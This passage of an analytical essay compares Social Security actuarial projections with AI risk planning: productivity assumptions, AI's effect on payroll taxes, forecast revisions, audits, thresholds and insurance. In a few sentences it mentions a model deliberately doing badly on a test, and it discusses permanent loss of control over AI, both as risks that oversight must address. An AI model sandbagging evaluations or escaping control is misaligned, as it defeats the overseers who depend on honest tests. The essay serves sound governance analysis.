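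This argument was stronger in 2019. Growth averaged 1.90 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, so the recent pace is no longer slow, although the pandemic makes those years hard to interpret. The method also responds slowly to change, because the actuaries rely on averages over 50 to 65 years. If output per hour grew by 3 percent a year for the next decade, the 65-year average would hardly move, because the 1960s, when growth was probably almost as fast, would drop out of it over the same period.

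### What the rates amount to over 75 years

The trustees' pessimistic, intermediate and optimistic rates look close together, but they compound:

- 1.0133⁷⁵ ≈ 2.7
- 1.0163⁷⁵ ≈ 3.4
- 1.0193⁷⁵ ≈ 4.2

An hour's work would therefore produce between 2.7 and 4.2 times as much in 75 years as it does today. The trustees' three sets of assumptions all fall within that range. If the White House's forecast of 2.41 percent annual growth for 2035 held for 75 years, the multiple would be about 6, and at 3.5 percent it would be about 13.

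The trustees' range is a reasonable summary of the long-run record. Growth averaged 1.78 percent a year from 1959 to 2024, which is within the range, even though computers and the internet spread during that period. The range is too narrow for shorter periods, since growth was well above the optimistic rate from 1948 to 1973 and again from 1995 to 2005. The trustees are in effect assuming that any AI boom will end, as those booms did, and that slower decades will offset it.

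### What other fiscal bodies assume

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) includes AI in its main projection. It expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. The expected effect of AI is small. Fortune (2026) reports that the office expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would be without AI.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives the growth rate behind that figure. The office adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy combines labour and capital, in private business outside farming. It has not published an AI figure for the years after 2036. Columbia Gorge News quotes Douglas Elmendorf, who used to run the office, as saying he would now assume "a bigger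 boost from artificial intelligence".

The White House is far more optimistic than the budget office about overall economic growth, forecasting 3.0 percent a year compared with 1.8 percent through 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) suggests that hopes for AI account for a significant part of that optimism. The administration's assumptions of faster growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates let it project that the deficit will halve in 10 years rather than double.

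Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility gives the most detailed official treatment of AI in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), which looks 50 years ahead. The office assumes that growth in total factor productivity will rise from 0.8 to 1.0 percent a year, partly because of AI and partly because the effects of Brexit will fade. It projects that output per hour will grow by an average of 1.4 percent a year. In November 2025 it had estimated that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8.

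The office also publishes high and low productivity scenarios, both based on past periods. The high one resembles the decades before the 2008 financial crisis and leaves GDP almost 17 percent above the main projection by 2075–76. The low one continues the slump since 2009 and leaves GDP about 35 percent below the main projection. A larger effect from AI is one reason for the high scenario, yet that scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, half of the highest AI estimate the office cites.

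### From modest gains to very fast growth

Economists' estimates of the AI boost differ mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will do. Models like Daron Acemoglu's treat the economy as a set of tasks. The gain in output is roughly the share of tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, multiplied by the cost saving on each. As an invented example, if AI cut costs by 30 percent on 5 percent of the economy's work, output would rise by 1.5 percent, or about 0.15 percent a year over a decade. If it did so on 25 percent of the work, output would rise by 7.5 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. These results are close to the two ends of the Office for Budget Responsibility's range.

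The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat more than the official forecasts. The underlying paper, which has the same title, gives typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

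These figures are not directly comparable with the trustees', because GDP also grows when more people work. But the trustees expect the number of workers to grow by only about 0.1 percent a year. At that pace, GDP growth of 2.5 percent requires output per hour to grow by about 2.4 percent, well above the trustees' optimistic rate. Unless the economists expected many more workers, their ordinary forecast for 2050 is outside the official range.

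The economists expected AI to advance quickly. They gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, where "moderate" included AI that completes five-day coding tasks and helps run laboratories. They thought the economic effects would lag because companies take years to reorganise, power plants and data centres take years to build, and ageing and trade conflicts slow growth.

The surveyed economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. In that scenario they expected growth of 3.5 percent a year, with an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent for 2050. At 7 percent, the economy would double about every 10 years. The survey closed in February 2026 and AI has advanced a great deal since,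 so the economists might now rate that scenario as more likely.

| Source | AI's contribution | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security trustees | None stated | Output per hour: 1.63% (range 1.33% to 1.93%) |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points through 2036 | GDP: 1.8% through 2036 |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | About 0.2 points over the next decade | Output per hour: 1.4% over 50 years |
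| Surveyed economists, main forecast | Their own expectations of AI progress | GDP: 2.5% |
| Surveyed economists, rapid progress | AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030 | GDP: 3.5% (range 1.0% to 7.0%) |

Models that produce still faster growth assume that machines can replace nearly all human labour, including research. Output then pays for more machines, which produce more output and more inventions, and growth no longer depends on how many people are born. But if even a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the rest of the economy. Several of the economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has no precedent.

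### Why more output need not mean more contributions

Social Security's income depends on taxable payroll, which is about $11 trillion in 2026, or roughly 35 percent of GDP. The rest of GDP includes profits, rents, fringe benefits and earnings above the contribution ceiling. If AI mainly increases those, the economy can grow a great deal without the program collecting much more.

This has already happened on a smaller scale. The 1983 reform was based on a forecast that average real wages would grow by 24 percent by 2000, and they grew by 28 percent. But the Roosevelt Institute finds that earnings rose by 62 percent for the 6 percent of workers above the taxable ceiling and by 17 percent for everyone else. The taxed share of earnings fell from 90 to about 82.6 percent, which left average taxable earnings about 5 percent lower than if wages had grown as forecast and the taxed share had stayed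 at 90 percent.

Fringe benefits have a similar effect. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) explains that taxable payroll will shrink as a share of workers' total compensation because health benefits keep growing. The trustees allow for this with a reduction of 0.09 percent a year, which adds up to between 6 and 7 percent over 75 years.

The projections make no allowance for a shift from pay to profits. They assume that workers' share of GDP will rise from 58.0 to 61.2 percent by 2035 and then stay constant. If the share stayed at 58.0 percent, payroll in 2035 would be about 5 percent lower than projected. The Office for Budget Responsibility finds considerable support among economists for the view that AI will reduce workers' share, but adds that new kinds of work could offset this, as they have in the past.

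Dynan and colleagues work through a severe case in which AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year, GDP after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would be without AI, the number of workers is 6 percent lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The table shows those numbers applied to Social Security. GDP without AI is set at 100, and the people who lose their jobs are assumed to have earned average pay.

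| | No AI boost | Everyone's income rises equally | All gains go to capital | All gains go to capital and 6% of jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Taxable payroll | 35 | 47.3 | 35 | 32.9 |
| Contributions at 12.4% | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Contributions as a share of GDP | 4.3% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

In the last column, the economy is a third larger but Social Security collects about 6 percent less. The rest of the government does better. Dynan and colleagues estimate that, if policy did not change, federal debt would end up lower by 49 percent of GDP, because spending would grow more slowly than GDP and the extra profits would bring in some tax. But those taxes go to the Treasury, and under current law Social Security could not use them to pay pensions unless Congress decided to transfer the money.

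The British office tests a more extreme shift, in which wages fall from 40 to 20 percent of GDP by 2075–76 while GDP stays as projected. Total tax revenue falls by nearly 4 percent of GDP, because the income that shifts from wages to profits is taxed at an average of 27 percent instead of 46 percent. The office calls the scenario highly stylised and puts it at the upper end of what economists have considered.

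If the wage share fell, a scheme that depended on payroll contributions would lose far more than a government that also taxes profits. Halving the wage share over 45 years would take about 1.5 percentage points a year off wage growth. The trustees' intermediate assumption is that real earnings grow by 1.14 percent a year, so earnings would instead fall by about 0.4 percent a year, whereas the trustees' most pessimistic assumption is growth of 0.53 percent.

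### Wages, jobs and longer lives

If AI raises ordinary wages, the scheme gains, but new pensions rise with wages too, which offsets part of the gain. Based on the trustees' test of faster earnings growth, if AI added 0.5 percentage points a year to wage growth across all workers, it would close only about a fifth of the present 75-year deficit.

Job losses raise costs relative to payroll. With 50 beneficiaries per 100 workers and the average benefit at 38 percent of average taxable earnings, the cost rate is 19 percent. If 6 percent of workers lose their jobs and everything else stays the same, there are 53 beneficiaries per 100 workers and the cost rate is about 20.2 percent. People who spend years out of work will draw smaller pensions, but those savings may come decades later.

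In the rapid scenario, the surveyed economists expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes about half of that drop to AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects 62.2 percent.

AI could also raise the scheme's costs by helping people live longer. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, include this effect in a 10-year model of the whole federal budget. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut annual deficits from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP. Longer lives, lost jobs, a shift of income to capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together cancel more than half of that reduction.

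Longevity would matter more over 75 years. The trustees assume that death rates will fall by 0.73 percent a year. If medical advances due to AI doubled that rate, the trustees' tests imply that Social Security's balance would worsen by roughly 1.1 percent of payroll. That would cancel nearly all the benefit of the faster wage growth that the trustees assume in their optimistic case.

### Caution in the main projection, and a separate scenario

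The actuaries have good reasons not to build a large AI boost into their best estimate. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that several major new technologies over the past 150 years did little to change how fast output per person grows. RAND, a research organisation, points out that earlier transformational technologies took time to have their full effect.

Wrongly including a boost from AI would also do more harm than wrongly leaving one out. If the trustees leave out a boost that then happens, Congress will have raised contributions or cut pensions more than necessary, but it can reverse some of that. If they include one that never happens, Congress may delay a repair that becomes more expensive every year. A generous AI assumption would also be politically convenient, and the White House's growth forecast shows how much such an assumption can change a projected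 deficit.

There is still a case for publishing an AI scenario beside the main projection, because the existing alternatives cannot replace one. The low-cost alternative assumes fast wage growth, low unemployment and slow progress against disease, and the high-cost alternative assumes the opposite of each. An AI boom might bring fast productivity growth, fewer jobs and longer lives together. The random simulations would not fully capture that combination either, because they do not randomly vary the share of people who work.

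Scenarios can be useful even without agreement on the odds. Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities to theirs and still learn which outcomes would hurt the budget. A scenario doesn't need a government's permission either. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Treasury minister explains that the Office for Budget Responsibility alone decides what goes into its long-range report. The office published its calculation on wages and profits the following July.

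The trustees could start from tests they already run. Added together, the effects of their low-cost assumption for wage growth and their high-cost assumption for falling death rates would improve the 75-year balance by about 0.4 points. Losing 6 percent of jobs would eventually raise the yearly cost rate by about 1.2 points, which could be enough to turn that gain into a loss.

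## Which actuarial practices could AI risk planning adopt?

AI governance already has some of the routine practices that accompany pension projections. The table lists five actuarial practices, the nearest AI governance counterpart to each in late 2026, and the sources of ideas for going further.

| Practice | Nearest AI counterpart | Basis for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Published assumptions | Expert reports, surveys and one public timeline model | Inference from pensions |
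| Itemised revisions | One private group's forecasts | Inference from pensions |
| Signed opinion | Companies' risk reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Inference, plus a published proposal to accredit auditors |
| Outside review of methods | Reviews that companies invite | Published proposal |
| Responses fixed in advance | Thresholds in safety frameworks | Published proposal for thresholds; inference for defaults |

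### Assumptions that anyone can look up

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a common official account of AI risk. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first edition in January 2025. The report reviews research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It doesn't give regulators a single set of inputs, with low and high alternatives, that they could use for planning and compare from year to year.

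Standing panels of forecasters produce numerical estimates. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. But a median answer does not show what each expert assumed, and no public body has to use it in planning.

A small research group comes closer to the pension practice. Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) can change its inputs on a website and see how the predicted dates move. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simple version with only three inputs. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The inputs are how much AI speeds up those engineers now, how fast the gain is growing, and how large the speed-up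 must be at the milestone:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The gain above normal speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Social Security actuaries test their projections by changing one input at a time, and the same test works on this formula. The alternative values below all appear in the August update.

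| Input changed | New value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up | 32 | September 2028 |

The present speed-up makes the most difference, and it is a fact about today rather than a forecast. The figure of 1.2 is the upper end of what METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in a study of software developers. METR thought its results were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they probably overestimate the benefit.

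To turn a model like this into an official set of assumptions, a legislature would have to require some body to publish one on a fixed date. The body would list measurable inputs, such as growth in computing power and the delay before freely available models match the best ones, with a central value and two alternatives for each. It would also have to state its assumptions about policy. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Its published notes implied that it was forecasting what would happen, but some of its forecasters assumed no deliberate slowdown. The project now assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Like the trustees' condition that the law stays the same, this gives readers a baseline against which to measure a policy's effect.

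A central case might suggest a consensus that does not exist. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about whole occupations. An average of those dates would be of little use to a planner.

An official body could avoid that problem by setting central values only for inputs that anyone can check within a few years. It would also need to say what it thinks those inputs imply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think the tests are a poor guide to it. Publishing the input values separately from the body's view of what they imply would let readers see which one they dispute.

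### Incident reports as experience data

Actuaries use the term "experience data" for the record of what has happened to a scheme's members. Little comparable data exists for AI, but two state laws will start to produce it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report them.

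These laws are mainly meant to get urgent news to officials. Actuaries would also want both states to define and count incidents in the same way, and to mark any incident that a company reported to both so that it isn't counted twice. They would also need a measure of exposure, just as a pension actuary divides deaths by the number of people who were at risk of dying. If AI incidents rose from 20 to 30 in a year while use of the models tripled, the rate per use would have halved, but someone who saw only the raw count might think things were getting worse.

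*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, constructs an index of incidents relative to usage. It recommends that the government require disclosure of severe AI incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other reports. The database would be modeled on the system that pilots and other aviation staff use to tell NASA about mistakes and near misses.

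Companies may report as little as they can if they fear that a report will bring a fine or a lawsuit. The aviation reporting system reduces that fear because NASA collects the reports but does not enforce the rules. A voluntary database could work the same way alongside the compulsory one, and it would fill up faster because near misses are more common than disasters. Actuaries could not use either database to calculate the frequency of catastrophes that have never happened.

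### Splitting up a changed forecast

The trustees itemise each change in the actuarial balance. The AI Futures Project did much the same in December 2025, when it replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. Both models predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a leading AI company would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With every input at its median, the predicted date moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

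The AI Futures Project published the approximate effect of each revision. It did not include elapsed time, but this can be calculated from the dates. Sorting the revisions into types is a matter of interpretation. All figures in the table are in years remaining until the milestone.

| Cause of change | Type | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Time remaining in the April 2025 version | | 1.8 |
| Eight months passed | Elapsed time | −0.7 |
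| AI's ability to do long tasks grew more slowly than predicted | New data | +0.6 |
| Other parameter estimates | Mostly judgement | +0.4 |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | New assumptions | +1.0 |
| AI speeds up AI research less before the milestone | New method and corrections | +2.0 |
| Experiments also need computing power | New method | +1.0 |
| Rounding | | −0.1 |
| Time remaining in the December 2025 version | | 6.0 |

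New methods and corrections account for about three of the five years, and new data for little more than half a year. Part of the two-year item came from correcting mistakes in the earlier model. That model assumed that software research never gets harder, so doubling research effort would double the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the meantime.

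Someone who saw only the two dates might have concluded that AI had stalled, and several newspapers did report a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their errors. Some compared the year the forecasters had once thought most likely with the new model's median, and others attributed Eli Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about half as far as the model's date for the coder had.

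The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

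The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of that was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. The largest item in December's itemised account was a decision to assume less help from AI before the milestone, so that is where to look for the error. The forecasters have begun to examine why the model was wrong but have reached no firm conclusion.

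They have not itemised their later revisions as fully. In April they listed four reasons, including new test results and Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the length of task an automated coder must be able to complete, but they did not say how much each one changed the forecast. Lifland's median for human-level AI moved from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035 between 2022 and mid-2024, and he writes that he has forgotten exactly why. A requirement to publish the reasons for each change, and their effects, when it was made would have preserved the explanation.

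California requires large AI developers that make a material change to their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. They do not have to state how much the change affects any estimate of risk.

The pension practice would also require a fixed publication date and a stable measure. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but other work delayed its second update of 2026 until mid-August. The project has also changed its headline milestone twice in a year. When forecasters adopt a new milestone or method, they would keep the series comparable by rerunning the old one for at least one more edition, as the project did for the superhuman coder milestone.

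A calendar need only set the minimum number of updates, so forecasters who think AI moves too fast for one could still publish extra updates whenever they liked. The November update, for example, appeared five days after METR's report, and waiting for January would have left readers with a forecast that its makers no longer believed. The next scheduled report would itemise every change since the previous scheduled report. The fixed date matters most in quiet periods, when a forecaster might prefer not to revisit a figure that is slowly becoming less accurate.

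A schedule can also include accuracy checks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. That figure weighted every category equally, and they showed that weighting every prediction equally gave 75 percent. They later raised their estimate to about 75 percent, and in August to between 70 and 90 percent. Kashin and colleagues wanted the Social Security actuaries to grade themselves every year in much the same way.

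### Who would sign?

AI developers publish risk reports, but these include nothing like the chief actuary's opinion. A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what such an opinion could add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

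The public sentence contained nothing false, but a professional who had to certify that it fairly conveyed the private version might still have objected, even without knowing the true speed-up. The chief actuary likewise certifies that the projections are reasonable, not that they are accurate.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors examine. Checking that a company ran the tests its framework requires is much easier than judging whether its estimate of catastrophic risk is reasonable, and a reader could easily mistake the first for the second.

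Few people are obviously qualified to sign the harder kind of opinion. Liu and Young, a consulting actuary and a business analyst, argue that the actuarial profession's experience in validating models and holding members accountable is a strong foundation for evaluating AI risks. Actuaries could check whether the assumptions are documented, consistent and honestly described, but most could not judge whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test. An opinion might therefore need signatures from both an AI evaluator and an actuary or other risk specialist, each responsible for a stated part.

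Professional discipline would be harder to arrange. In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints against actuaries, whose professional bodies can suspend or expel them. No equivalent body covers AI evaluators. Trout and colleagues propose accreditation programmes for outside auditors, and an accrediting body could withdraw its approval. The pension record suggests that the body should punish people for ignoring or misdescribing evidence, not for honest forecasts that turn out wrong. It also suggests that a signatory employed by the developer would need the kind of protection against dismissal that the chief actuary has.

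The most serious practical risk of signed opinions is false reassurance. Actuaries base theirs on mortality tables and more than a century of shared practice. An AI evaluator who signed an opinion on the chance of losing control of a model would have neither, but the public might trust both opinions equally. Evaluators could reduce this risk by certifying only what the evidence supports and declining, in writing, to give an opinion on the rest. Actuaries are already allowed to disclaim an assumption this way, and a long list of disclaimers in an AI report would at least show readers how much no one could certify.

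### Outside review of methods

METR's work at Anthropic is a recent example of outside review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

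METR also tested how much its answer depended on its methods. In its main calculation, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) opened its report with "around twice as quickly", so headline AI estimates seem to omit their ranges, as headline depletion dates do.

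An outsider can review a method without a company's invitation if the forecaster publishes enough detail. *AI 2027* came with published code and appendices, and it mentioned that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal examined the timeline model in detail and noted that some of those reviewers had seen only parts of the text. The forecasters then acknowledged that a graph they had circulated did not properly represent the model's typical path, and they dropped one of their arguments.

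Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose something more systematic. They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that mature industries often require risk modelling that follows international standards. All five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. One arrangement they suggest for AI has three parts:

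- Regulators require developers to model how their systems could cause harm.
- Independent experts audit the models.
- Regulators compare the results with limits on risk that they have set beforehand, and decide whether to certify the system for release.

Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" to mean tracing each path from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each outcome is. They argue that most published AI work stops at testing what a model can do, which is only an input to those estimates. Suppose 500 criminal groups try to break into hospital networks each year and 2 percent succeed, resulting in 10 break-ins. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3 percent and draws in another 100 groups, there are 18. A score on a hacking test doesn't measure the new success rate, the number of new groups, or how much a break-in would harm patients.

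A reviewer taking this approach would ask whether the developer had left out any paths to harm and whether it had treated related events as independent. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates often neglect links between events. They leave open who should do the modelling, who should audit it, how to share the results and which international bodies should set standards. For auditing, the American technical panels suggest mixing professions, so that someone is likely to question each profession's habits. But no law required those panels, and they lapsed after 2019. An AI review that depends on an invitation could lapse too, so a legislature that wants one should set its date and name a body to appoint the reviewers.

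Secrecy is the main obstacle. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. The worry is legitimate, since publishing the details of faster AI research could spread the risk under review. But the redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis, and the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues depend heavily on that analysis.

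To protect readers, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A public authority could go further by appointing a second reviewer with the same access, so that readers would not have to trust a single organisation. This would be slower and would expose the confidential material to more people, but regulators in other fields routinely examine confidential evidence.

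### Thresholds and who can waive them

A capability threshold in a safety framework, such as a model's ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon, resembles the trigger of an automatic adjustment mechanism. Under Swedish and German pension rules, though, the law defines the measure, a public agency calculates it and a formula determines the adjustment. An AI developer generally sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rule.

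The power to change a rule matters most when the rule becomes burdensome. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers in California to follow their published frameworks, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish their reasons. Legislators who softened pension rules had to pass a law, and opponents could vote against them, but a company's management can amend its framework without asking anyone who bears the risk.

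A rule with a single sharp threshold also works poorly when people disagree about whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a restriction began at a speed-up of exactly 2, an indicator of 1.97 would not trigger it, even though METR's range for the true figure ran from 1.3 to 3.

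Sweden's pension system now applies only a third of the correction in any one year, so a small error in the balance ratio has a small effect. An AI rule could likewise start with mild measures, such as more frequent testing, at a low threshold and restrict the model's use only at a higher one.

A default modeled on Canada's rule could apply when a developer and an outside assessor disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. For 60 days, the developer could keep using the model but not release it more widely. The restriction would lapse if a regulator did not publish a decision with reasons within that time. The developer would want to settle quickly to avoid the delay, and the regulator would want to decide in time to keep its power over the release. Only the regulator could waive the restriction early, and it would have to do so publicly. Canada's own default is untested, so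 it is weak evidence that such a rule would work under pressure.

Touzet and colleagues want regulators to set limits in terms of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, and argue that how much risk a society should tolerate is a question for democratic debate. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, so a workable rule might use capability tests as the trigger, with regular reviews of whether the trigger still corresponds to the chosen level of risk.

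Developers have a strong objection to any binding pause because their competitors may not stop. A compulsory pension scheme can cut benefits without losing members to a rival, but an AI company that holds back a model may lose customers and staff to a less careful company, and the world may be no safer. A law that applied the same trigger to every developer in a large market would answer much of this objection, since none could gain by ignoring it there, though it would not bind developers that stayed out of that market. Milder measures, such as extra testing and reporting, are therefore easier to set in advance than a long halt.

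### What insurers could add

Insurance premiums could provide a further check on developers' safety claims. If an insurer charges one company $300,000 and a similar company $600,000 for the same annual cover, it probably thinks the second has weaker safeguards. Premiums are a better guide to which company is riskier than to how likely a loss is, because they also include the insurer's costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty.

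Few such prices are available at present. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent coverage", ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for its risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature controls over autonomous agents.

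Insurers usually enter a new field by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for frontier AI because the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to this year's. They suggest replacing some of the missing data with performance tests, much as insurers of computer networks can hire people to try to break into them.

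Catastrophes are harder to insure because the losses may occur at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year and set its prices accordingly. If all the clients depend on the same AI model and one flaw would affect them all, it might receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in one. The second case is plausible because three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They conclude that the worst risks will need special arrangements, possibly including an insurer owned jointly by the developers, bonds whose investors lose money in a disaster, and government support.

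Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for making developers buy catastrophe cover. A company worth $50 billion that might cause $500 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the $450 billion it could never pay. Insurance can make this worse, since an insured company also has less reason to be careful about losses it could have paid for itself. It helps only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and refusals of cover outweigh that effect. Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. It would encourage a few large developers to form a specialised insurer together, and bar them from meeting the requirement with an insurer that covers only its own parent company.

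Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so the proposal should be treated with some caution. But joint ownership would give each developer a direct financial interest in the others' safety, because all of them would pay for one member's disaster. The insurer could also require access to confidential evidence as a condition of cover, whereas an outside reviewer who depends on an invitation can't require it.

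## Where does the actuarial method fail for AI risk?

Pension actuaries can project 75 years ahead because several conditions hold, at least roughly. Most of the people who will draw pensions in 50 years are already alive. Birth rates, death rates and wages usually change slowly. Actuaries can measure every loss in one unit, such as a percentage of taxable payroll. People don't try to make forecasts of births and deaths wrong. If a forecast does turn out to be wrong, a legislature can raise contributions or cut benefits later.

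Some AI harms meet more of these conditions than others. The table compares pensions with AI-enabled fraud and with permanent loss of control over a highly capable AI system.

| Condition | Pensions | AI-assisted fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can count the people or systems involved decades ahead | Mostly | Victims, but not tools | No |
| Trends are slow | Usually | No | No |
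| Losses have a common unit | Yes | Mostly money | No |
| Nobody acts against the forecast | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| People can correct errors later | Yes | Mostly | No |

An insurer could sell cover against AI fraud one year at a time and raise the price if claims were higher than expected. This is ordinary actuarial work, even though a 75-year projection of AI fraud would be worthless. The same approach fails for loss of control, because there are no claims to learn from and there would be no chance to adjust the price afterward.

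### Nothing to count

Everyone who will be 65 or older in 2076 is at least 15 now, so pension actuaries start by counting people who are already alive. AI planners have no equivalent starting point because the systems of 2036 do not exist yet, and the companies that will build them may not exist either.

The list of things that could go wrong is also incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicines. If a regulator worries that a new drug will damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to treat it, so the regulator mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. For frontier AI, analysts would have to describe the damage before they could estimate how often it happens.

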